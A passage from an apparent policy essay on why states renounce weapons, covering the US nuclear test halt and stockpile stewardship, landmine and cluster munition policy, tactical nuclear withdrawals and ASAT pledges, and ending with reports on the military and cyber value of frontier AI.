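- The United States could not test before 1 July 1993.
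- From then until 30 September 1996 it could carry out at most 15 tests, mainly to add safety features to existing warheads. One test a year could check reliability if the president certified that this was vital to national security and Congress did not object. Britain, which had no test site of its own, could use up to three of the 15.
- After 30 September 1996 it could not test at all, unless another country tested after that date.

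Hatfield first proposed his amendment without an exception for foreign tests, but the final law included one. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The first of these tests lifted the prohibition, so since 1998 the American halt has depended on each president's choice.

In September the House accepted the Senate's terms by 224 votes to 151, and Bush dropped his veto threat. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that he did so partly because Democrats had attached the limits to a bill that also paid for a huge science project in Texas, a state Bush needed for re-election (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*). The Independent described him as "reluctant" when he signed.

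The decision rule treats a state as a single actor, but in 1992 Congress and the administration weighed the value of testing against the gains from a halt and reached opposite conclusions. The president then accepted Congress's position, partly for a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### The fifteen tests that nobody carried out

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. To her staff's surprise, she did not agree at once. She called a meeting that included outside critics, among them von Hippel, whose account is the main source for what followed.

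The laboratories wanted to try a less sensitive explosive in the navy's missile warheads, check one warhead of each type, make some designs more robust and fill gaps in their understanding of physics. They also wanted to learn about the kinds of device a new nuclear state might build.

These requests are good evidence of how valuable testing was at the time, since the laboratories had every reason to present their best cases. The only new safety feature they proposed was the less sensitive explosive, which the navy had already rejected because it would have made warheads larger and heavier and so shortened the range of its missiles. The laboratories also did not appear to have specific doubts about the reliability of any warhead. Von Hippel opposed testing, so he may have judged the proposals too harshly, but the navy had no such bias when it rejected the explosive.

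O'Leary concluded that the tests were unnecessary. Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all disagreed with her, but that Clinton took her side. In his radio address of 3 July 1993, Clinton granted that more tests could bring "some additional improvements in safety and reliability". He decided against them because they would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would lead other nations to resume testing.

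Clinton was therefore giving up tests that he publicly said had some value, because he expected to gain more by stopping. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs was also still defending the tests in 1993, whereas the Chiefs had conceded before Nixon gave up biological weapons that they did not feel strongly about them.

### How Reis reconciled the laboratories with a test ban

O'Leary's refusal left the laboratories without the work they had organised themselves around for decades. Von Hippel recalls the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, telling her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they were paid as much for not testing as they had been for testing.

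Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programmes in August 1993, turned this into a policy. In *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, his own account edited by Spivey (2020) for a Los Alamos magazine, he begins by explaining that the president wanted a comprehensive test ban but the laboratories had traditionally opposed one. Reis asked each laboratory to send a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist to a private meeting. He told them that they would probably build no more new weapons and carry out no more tests, and that they would have to judge the health of ageing warheads by experiment and simulation. He thought the laboratories could not resist working on such a hard scientific problem, "because that's what scientists love to do."

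The Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship programme gave each laboratory a major new facility and a supercomputer. The programme could have failed. Its planners thought they needed computers 10,000 times as fast as the best then available, and that they had about ten years to get them before the last experts with testing experience retired.

Pentagon officials also had doubts, and told Reis that they always tested their aircraft before flying them. He suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did so and said that somebody should ask them every year. This became the annual assessment, in which the directors must report if they think the country has to test again. The requirement gave the laboratories a good deal of power over policy, and gave people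 who distrusted the ban a reason to accept it.

Clinton added another safeguard by ordering the government to stay able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. The halt therefore gave up less than a permanent ban would have, because the United States could test again if its judgement proved wrong.

Seven years after testing halted, many informed people were still not convinced that a substitute existed. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, had written to the Senate that stewardship was not yet mature enough for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Reis and his co-authors accept that such scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

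### The JASON study

In the summer of 1995, while Clinton was deciding what kind of test ban to support, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, studied what the United States would gain from further testing. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reported that the country could have high confidence in the warheads it planned to keep, based on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years.

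Their argument relies on the performance margin, which is the lowest yield expected from the primary minus the lowest yield the warhead needs from it. In an invented example, a warhead needs at least 5 kilotons from its primary, which is expected to give at least 6, so the margin is 1 kiloton. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) If ageing could reduce the yield by 0.8 kilotons, the margin could shrink to 0.2. But if engineers adjust the boost gas so that the primary gives at least 7 kilotons when new, the margin after ageing would still be 1.2. Engineers can widen margins this way during ordinary maintenance, and Drell and colleagues thought this deserved a higher priority than small nuclear tests.

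They also considered what tests of different sizes could contribute:

| Yield | What the test can examine | Judgement for the American stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 pounds of TNT | Safety if the explosive goes off at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Fission before boosting begins | A partial and possibly misleading guide |
| About 500 tons | Ignition of the boost gas | Some added confidence, if tests continue indefinitely |
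| Above 10 kilotons | Whether the repair of a serious fault works | Might become necessary, though they expected no such fault |

The 500-ton tests were the hardest to dismiss. If a small test shows that the boost gas in a primary ignites, scientists can estimate with some confidence how the same primary would perform with full boosting. But the warheads that most needed checking would be those that engineers rebuilt years later with parts made by new methods. A few years of tests in the 1990s would improve the theory without showing whether those later warheads worked. To check them, testing would have to continue for as long as the stockpile existed, and a complete ban would become a limit on the size of tests. Drell and colleagues agreed that such tests could add confidence, but ranked them below stewardship and wider margins.

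All this assumed that the United States would keep to the policy Bush had announced in 1992 of developing no new warhead designs. Further tests add little when a country wants to maintain designs it has already tested many times, but they could add a great deal if it wants new ones. In its 1992 statement to the Senate, Livermore had called for "binary" warheads that keep the explosive and the plutonium apart until after launch, which would make them accident-proof. If that had been the goal, the same laboratories with the same data would have had much more use for tests.

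The laboratories also argued that existing warheads, which designers had refined to get the most yield from the least weight, could not stay reliable without testing, so the country needed replacements with larger margins. They pursued this idea until 2008. By then, according to von Hippel, most of the American nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that it understood the old designs well enough to keep them indefinitely.

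### Why a halt favours the state with the most data

China is known to have carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, less than a twentieth of the American total. If each country carried out 20 more, the American total would grow by 2% and the Chinese total by 44%. The number of tests is a crude measure of knowledge, since scientists can learn more from one well-instrumented explosion than from several poorly instrumented ones. Still, a country with little data will usually learn more from its next test than a country with a lot.

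The usefulness of small tests differs in the same way. Drell and colleagues saw limited value for the United States in tests too small to start boosting. But an undetected test below 100 tons could help another country check safety and develop unboosted low-yield weapons, according to a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026). With tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could improve its implosion designs and confirm that some untried ones work.

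A halt that everyone observes therefore preserves the American lead. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos in 1993 when it was asking for six tests, argued in November 2025 that renewed American testing would allow Russia and China to test too and so catch up.

This resembles the argument that biological weapons were an equaliser. In both cases a strong state gains if others cannot acquire what it gives up, so the gains from restraint may explain the decision as well as the weapon's low value does. In 1993, however, the laboratories thought a test ban would favour Russia in at least one respect, because Russian warheads were heavier for their yield and the laboratories expected such designs to last better without testing.

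The leading state keeps its advantage only if others stop too, and they did not all stop at once. China tested eight times between October 1993 and July 1996, and France six times in 1995 and 1996. Clinton had threatened to prepare new American tests. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House staff, urged him not to carry out the threat, because Russia and Britain would probably follow an American test, and that would endanger the extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. The United States did not test. It was willing to let China learn from a few more explosions while a worldwide ban was within reach, whereas the armies Morrow studied were usually less patient in wartime.

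### What stewardship has cost and achieved

Halting tests saved little or no money. The planners expected stewardship to cost $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as testing. By 2019 the Energy Department was spending well above its Cold War level on weapons, although the country had about 80% fewer operational warheads than at the end of the Cold War. Von Hippel attributes part of this growth to poor management rather than to stewardship. For the 2026 fiscal year the government requested $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering alone, $1.1 billion more than the year before.

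Some of the money went to keeping institutions open. The National Ignition Facility cost $3.5 billion, and von Hippel calls it a lifeline for Livermore, a laboratory that some officials thought redundant after the Cold War. The weapons laboratories were best placed to declare a test ban unsafe, so paying them to make it work was part of the cost of a ban.

The scientific results have been good. Reis and colleagues report that by 2016 the programme had exceeded its original goal for computing speed by a factor of 200. One of the largest unknowns was how plutonium ages, because scientists feared that helium from radioactive decay would collect in large voids and weaken the metal. They have not seen this happen, and in 2006 the laboratories estimated that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years. Engineers have extended the lives of warheads by another 20 to 30 years.

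Every annual assessment up to 2016 ended with a letter in which the secretaries of defense and energy certified the stockpile. In 2020 Reis and two co-authors wrote that many people in the weapons community thought the stockpile was more robust than when testing stopped. They are not neutral, since Reis designed the programme and both co-authors worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs it. But a congressional advisory panel concluded in 2014 that the programme had sustained confidence in the deterrent. In August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

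Simulation cannot fully remove doubt about the stockpile, so confidence in it is an expert judgement. As of 2016 nobody had complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosives crush it, and nobody has seen a rebuilt warhead explode.

Testing was therefore more valuable in 1992 than it looks now, because the best substitutes came later. The halt helped to lower that value by giving the laboratories a reason to develop those substitutes and a generous budget to do it. The American gas arsenal, by contrast, lost value because stigma left it underfunded.

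Computer simulation may only partly explain why testing could stop. The navy's refusal of the safer explosive suggests that the 15 tests in dispute would have been of modest use even without the new computers. The laboratories also had data from about 1,000 explosions when the halt began, and a country that had stopped after 50 could not have gained the same confidence from computers.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

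In October 2025, President Trump instructed the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", although, as Lewis and Stein point out, the Department of Energy tests them. Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

On 6 February 2026 the State Department official Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating the test ban treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

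According to DiNanno, China hid its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang reports estimates that a cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

The seismic data are inconclusive. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event a magnitude of 2.75. The treaty's monitoring organisation recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Its system can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from that data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a signal. The waves could fit an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns,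 and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The treaty allows inspections in such cases, but only once it enters into force.

The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by autumn 2026. It set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but NNSA (2026) describes this as a chemical blast to help scientists detect decoupled nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech its director, Daryl Kimball, gave on 9 October, still treats American testing as a threat that Trump has not carried out.

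Those who favour resuming tests make several arguments. Yeaw said in a talk at the Hudson Institute that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", as *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test* reported. He also expects China's arsenal to match the American one within four or five years, according to Newsday. In 2024 a former official from the first Trump administration called for tests of new weapons so that the United States could stay ahead of Russia and China combined. In 2020 some supporters of a test hoped it would give the government leverage in arms talks.

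Opponents of testing answer that other countries would follow. Experts cited by Defense News agreed, and thought rivals would use the opportunity to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned in a speech of reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, said that neither science nor military necessity justified testing.

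### How stable is a judgement of low value?

The two sides disagree more about rivals and goals than about warhead physics. None of the arguments above for resuming tests is that an existing American warhead has a fault only an explosion could reveal. For the purpose Drell and colleagues had in mind, testing appears to be no more valuable than it was in 1995.

But the goal may be changing. If the United States decides it needs new designs to stay ahead of two large nuclear rivals, its policy will no longer match that assumption, and testing will become more valuable. This could happen without any scientific discovery or fault in the stockpile.

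The gains from restraint may also have shrunk. Clinton counted on other countries to hold back, and if China has been testing in secret, it has held back less than he hoped. But the United States would not necessarily gain by testing too. A secret test has to be small or muffled to escape detection. If the halt collapsed, China could test openly at full yield and would probably learn much more. An American test in response to the alleged Chinese one might therefore increase the disadvantage that Yeaw wants to avoid.

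A state's judgement that it can do without a weapon or a test can last for decades and still depend on conditions outside its control. The American judgement about nuclear testing survived Chinese and French tests in the 1990s and later tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. It came under serious pressure when American officials began to believe that China was both cheating and growing stronger, on evidence that outsiders could not confirm. In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Visits could not establish what happened in June 2020, but they might make each side less afraid of what the other is doing now.

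## Landmines, tactical nuclear weapons and other cases that test the rule

If states give up weapons because those weapons add little, they should want them back when the weapons become more useful. The United States has faced similar pressure to resume nuclear testing since 2025. Several governments have already reversed their restraint on landmines and cluster munitions.

### American mine policy since 1992

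An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. Armies use them to slow infantry, but a forgotten minefield can kill civilians for decades. A "persistent" mine stays live indefinitely, while a non-persistent one destroys or deactivates itself after a set time.

The United States began restricting landmines before any treaty banned them. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on exporting them, and in January 1997 the Clinton administration declared a permanent export ban, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. In 1994 the United States was the first country to call for the mines' "eventual elimination", according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*. But Clinton did not sign the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, because it would have ruled out mines in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea.

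Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces most of the changes that followed:

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Stops using persistent mines outside Korea |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Promises to stop using them in Korea too after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Bars all anti-personnel mines outside Korea and ends their production |
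| 2020 | Trump | Lets commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Limits use to Korea again |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends non-persistent mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Removes the limit to Korea again |

The restriction on persistent mines survived every change of president. Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now the Department of War, kept it in the interim policy he issued in December 2025 (US Department of War, *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines*, 2025). Activated American mines must still destroy themselves within 30 days. The armed forces could spare persistent mines because non-persistent ones do much the same job. In 2020 the department estimated a six in a million chance that one of its mines would stay active too long.

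Non-persistent mines had no such substitute, and the restrictions on them did not last. The military's opinion of them hardly changed. Just Security reported that in 2014 the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted Obama's limits but called mines "a valuable tool" and wanted an effective replacement. In 2020 the White House said that the limits could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". In 2025 Hegseth described the military uses of mines in almost the same words as the US Department of Defense's 2020 memorandum.

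The policy therefore changed with the party in the White House, while the stated military value (*m*) stayed roughly the same. The presidents differed in how much they expected to gain from restraint (*b*), or in how much weight they gave those gains. Obama and Biden wanted the United States to be able to join the treaty eventually, and Trump did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that the decision depends on the expected gains as well as on the weapon's military value.

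Biden's transfers of landmines to Ukraine fit better with a change in the weapon's military value. His defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Russia was now sending soldiers forward on foot to prepare the way for its vehicles, and Ukraine needed mines to stop them. The administration had restricted American use of landmines in 2022, but it made an exception once it saw a pressing military need.

Hegseth gave officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, and his interim rules apply until he signs one. These rules set no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines. In March 2026, photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, Iran, showed what experts identified as American anti-tank mines, apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Aircraft drop these mines with a system that can also scatter anti-personnel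 mines. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether American forces had used both kinds and what the current policy was.

American policy on cluster munitions also depended on a substitute. These weapons scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. In 2008 the Pentagon decided to stop using the less reliable types by 2019. In 2017 it postponed the ban indefinitely, as Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon argued that it did not yet have enough safer munitions to replace them. A replacement for persistent mines was already in service, and the restriction on those mines held.

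### Leaving the mine ban treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had recommended leaving in March 2025, saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*).

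Finland gave more specific reasons. Its armed forces concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be easy for conscripts to use, according to The Barents Observer's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and relies on conscripts to defend it.

These exits undo treaty commitments, so they are only indirect evidence about unilateral renunciation. Finland's case is closer to unilateral renunciation than joining a treaty usually is, because Russia never joined the treaty. When Finland joined in 2012, it gave up its mines without getting any restraint from the one neighbour it was preparing to fight.

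Finland destroyed the last of its more than one million mines in August 2015 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2015)). It bought substitutes, including drones, night vision devices, rocket launchers and directed fragmentation charges, which fire metal fragments in one direction. The armed forces expect new mines in 2027, but they still consider the substitutes vital and intend the mines to complement them (Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*).

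The military value of the new mines is disputed. The Finnish think tank SaferGlobe (2025) consulted experts abroad, who generally thought that anti-personnel mines would delay an enemy only to a limited extent. It also noted that modern mines that soldiers switch on and off remotely seem very similar to explosives the treaty already allows. If so, Finland may have left the treaty for a small military gain.

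Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the Ottawa Convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters reporter Fouche that it was important to keep up a global stigma against mines. He also pointed to Norway's modern defences, according to UNN's *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*. He said that mines "have no place in modern warfare" (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025)). Norway may therefore have stayed because it needs mines less, because it values the stigma more, or both. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, so we cannot separate these explanations by comparing Norway with Finland.

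The timing suggests that a greater threat was only part of the cause. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the five governments did not announce their plans to leave until March and April 2025. Military reviews take time, and the governments may have learned more about mines from the war. Leaving together may also have reduced the damage to each country's reputation. Most members did not follow. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that 162 countries were committed to the ban in November 2026, including three that had recently joined.

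Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Its government argued that the weapons were effective against large attacking forces and that Russia was using them in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention. Norway, which helped create it, remained a member. Lithuania had no stockpile of cluster munitions, so it gave up very little by joining, and it left to regain the option of acquiring them.

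### The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991, without waiting for Soviet agreement, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in or near a battle, from surface ships and attack submarines.

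Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later recalled that he had already proposed scrapping the nuclear shells because they were troublesome, expensive to modernise and no longer necessary when conventional weapons were so accurate, but the army and the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had resisted. Earlier decisions support Powell's account. In 1989 the navy had decided to retire three types of short-range nuclear weapon and asked for nothing in return. In May 1990 Bush had cancelled a replacement for the Lance missile and further modernisation of nuclear shells in Europe.

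The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe had also removed most of the targets. Lance missiles had a range of about 130 kilometres, so from bases in western Germany they could reach only the rest of Germany and countries that were leaving the Soviet bloc. The United States had plenty of long-range missiles as substitutes, and it kept several hundred air-dropped nuclear bombs in Europe.

Bush expected a large gain from his promises. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, his advisers feared that the Soviet government would lose control of thousands of tactical warheads spread across the republics. A treaty would have taken too long to negotiate. Gorbachev answered within eight days with similar promises, and by mid-1992 the warheads in the other republics had gone back to Russia.

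Low military value made these weapons easier to give up, but the chance to get Soviet warheads under control better explains why Bush acted that September. The restraint has lasted on land but weakened at sea. Congress has since ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which will reverse part of the 1991 decision. Neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials have estimated that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range warheads.

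### The neutron bomb

In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planned to use it against Soviet tank crews in West Germany. Older battlefield warheads could also stop tanks but would have done more damage to nearby towns.

The armed forces wanted the neutron bomb. Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander, favoured it, and Carter's main foreign policy and defence advisers urged him to go ahead. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union would find a nuclear threat more credible if NATO could carry it out with less harm to its own side. Carter was uneasy about a weapon that newspapers described as killing people and sparing buildings, and no European government would clearly commit to accepting it.

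Carter hoped that deferring the weapon would avoid that political burden and encourage Soviet restraint. He said his final decision would depend partly on how far the Soviet Union restrained its own arms programmes, so the deferral was conditional rather than a full renunciation. The Soviet Union continued to deploy SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered full production of the weapon.

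Lamberth and Scharre list neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons among the cases in which the superpowers held back without a formal agreement. For neutron bombs, that is right about deployment, since the United States kept its warheads at home rather than in Europe. But it did build them. It gave them up only after 1991, when Bush scrapped the missiles and shells that carried them, and by then the warheads had little military use.

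### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind.

Pentagon leaders had already moved in that direction. In July 2021 Austin told the armed forces to limit long-lived debris in space, and in December his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, said she would like all nations to refrain from tests that create it. The United States knew it could shoot down a satellite because it had done so in 2008. It could still test a missile against an empty point in space and jam satellites' signals.

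The expected gain was large because the United States operates more satellites than any other country and so has the most to lose from debris. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against, and more than 30 other governments have made the same promise. As with nuclear testing, a country that already had its data stopped tests from which others might have learned more. The sacrifice was smaller than in 1991 because Harris gave up a kind of test but no weapons.

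### Weapons that states kept, and valuable ones they gave up

Any list of renunciations leaves out weapons of little value that states kept. In 2022 the United States still had about three million anti-personnel mines, although it had used only one such munition since 1991. This shows that a government may keep a large stock of a weapon it hardly ever uses. The mines were not necessarily useless, since a weapon can deter without being used and planners worried about a North Korean invasion.

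Armed forces also routinely discard obsolete weapons without calling it renunciation. The navy's 1989 decision attracted little attention because it only retired weapons the navy no longer wanted. A government makes a public promise when it expects the promise itself to bring a benefit, such as a response from a rival or praise abroad. If a weapon merely has low value, the government more often stores it or quietly disposes of it.

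Examples of states giving up valuable weapons are harder to find. The best-known candidate is South Africa, which had dismantled its six completed nuclear weapons by 1991 and announced this in 1993. It had no substitute for them. But Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the weapons were probably losing value before President F. W. de Klerk acted. Much of the evidence about his reasons comes from his own later statements. Some historians also suspect that his government did not want its successor to inherit the weapons, a motive separate from their military value.

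In the 1950s Sweden's supreme commander wanted nuclear weapons. Many officers lost interest in the 1960s, when they saw how much money a nuclear programme would take from conventional forces, and Sweden gave up the option when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil under a 1994 agreement that brought it aid and security assurances. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have used the weapons, though it might in time have gained control of them. After Russia's later invasions, the sacrifice looks larger than it did to many officials in 1994.

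### The cases side by side

Some of these ratings are disputed. As far as possible, each reflects what officials thought before the decision. States acted largely alone in the first thirteen cases, and under an agreement or foreign pressure in the rest.

| Case | Marginal value judged beforehand | Substitute | Expected gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sawback bayonet, First World War | Low | Ordinary bayonets | Safer treatment of captured soldiers | Withdrawn |
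| Sweden, nuclear option, 1960s | Contested, falling | Conventional forces | Money, slower nuclear spread | Given up |
| US, biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | Standing, slower spread | Given up |
| US, toxins, 1970 | Low, with some promise | Nerve agents | Credibility of the 1969 decision | Given up |
| US, neutron bomb, 1978 | High | Older battlefield warheads | Less political friction, Soviet restraint | Built from 1981 |
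| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985 | Unclear, but the military wanted them | None at the time | A matching American halt | Resumed |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons, about 1990 | Contested, falling | None | An end to isolation | Dismantled |
| US, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low, though the army disagreed | Bombs, long-range missiles, accurate conventional arms | Control of Soviet warheads | Withdrawn, partial return planned at sea |
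| US, nuclear tests, 1992 | Contested, probably modest | Simulation, mostly built later | Slower nuclear spread | Halted, in doubt since 2025 |
| US, persistent mines, 1996 | Low outside Korea | Self-destructing mines | Fewer civilian casualties | Restriction kept |
| US, other anti-personnel mines, 2014 and 2022 | Moderate | None the military accepted | A path into the treaty | Reversed in 2020 and 2025 |
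| US, less reliable cluster munitions, 2008 | High | Safer munitions, which came late | Fewer civilian casualties | Postponed indefinitely |
| US, destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Tests without debris, jamming | Less debris, a wider norm | Many states followed, Russia and China did not |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons, 1972 | Unclear | Nuclear weapons | Diplomatic credit | Kept in secret |
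| US, chemical weapons, 1990–91 | Moderate, falling | Nuclear weapons, perhaps | Soviet cuts, a worldwide ban | Destroyed |
| Iraq, banned weapons, 1990s | High | Few | Relief from sanctions | Suspended, but not believed |
| Ukraine, Soviet nuclear weapons, 1994 | Contested | None | Aid, security assurances | Given up |
| Finland, mines, 2012 | Moderate | Drones, directed charges and others | Standing | Left the treaty in 2026 |
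| Baltic states and Poland, mines | Lower before the Russian threat grew | Other defences | Standing | Left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | Low, no stockpile | Other artillery | Standing | Left in 2025 |
| Syria, chemical weapons, 2013 | High | Few | No American air strikes | Partly kept |

### How far the pattern holds

Low military value is a better predictor of which renunciations last than of which ones governments attempt. Of the thirteen largely unilateral cases, four were reversed or postponed indefinitely: the neutron bomb, the Soviet test halt, the wider American mine restrictions and the cluster munitions ban. In all four, the armed forces wanted to keep the option. Among the other nine, military value was low in six and disputed in three.

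Governments sometimes overruled military objections. Congress stopped nuclear testing over the laboratories' objections, and Bush scrapped nuclear shells that the army had wanted to keep. In both cases, however, other informed people in the government had already doubted the value of the tests or the shells. No case in the table clearly shows a state acting alone to permanently give up something that nearly all its officials valued highly while its enemies were as threatening as before.

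Low military value therefore looks close to necessary for a lasting unilateral renunciation, but this conclusion depends heavily on the cases of Sweden, South Africa and American nuclear testing. If South Africa's weapons were still highly valuable in 1990, then a state has given up a valuable weapon unilaterally and for good, and low value is not necessary. Hindsight can also influence the ratings of military value. It is easy to call the neutron bomb valuable because Reagan later built it, and nuclear tests dispensable because the warheads have remained reliable without them.

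States do not always give up weapons of low military value. The Soviet Union kept a huge germ weapons programme of doubtful use, and the United States kept millions of mines it hardly used. The table cannot show how often low value leads to renunciation, because nobody has listed all the weapons of little value that states stored or quietly scrapped.

Nine of the thirteen cases are also American, and few other states have had as many alternative weapons. Finland's armed forces spent years replacing their mines with other weapons, but still wanted mines back when the threat from Russia grew.

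## What frontier AI, and a delay in it, is worth to a state

The third premise of the argument is that frontier AI has high military and economic value, and current evidence supports this. But a state that slows its AI development, like one that halts nuclear tests, keeps what it has already built. It gets better models some months later than it could have, and its loss depends on what those months are worth.

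### Military value

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the American military's use of AI. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Hegseth wants AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

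American forces have already used frontier models in combat operations. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that they relied on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, in Iran. Claude ran inside Maven, a decision-making system from the contractor Palantir, and helped to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. It was also reportedly key to the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

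The timing makes the reports about Iran more informative. On 27 February the Pentagon barred its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later American forces were still relying on Claude, and the Pentagon had six months to remove it from its systems. But the Pentagon signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban. Evidently the armed forces could not give up a frontier model at short notice, though their leaders thought Claude itself was replaceable.

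China is also investing. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The spending shows what the army wants, even if the prototypes never work well in battle. In early 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which suggests they don't want to limit how they might use it.

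The clearest measurements come from cyber operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, asked GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. GLM 5.3 is a Chinese "open-weight" model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

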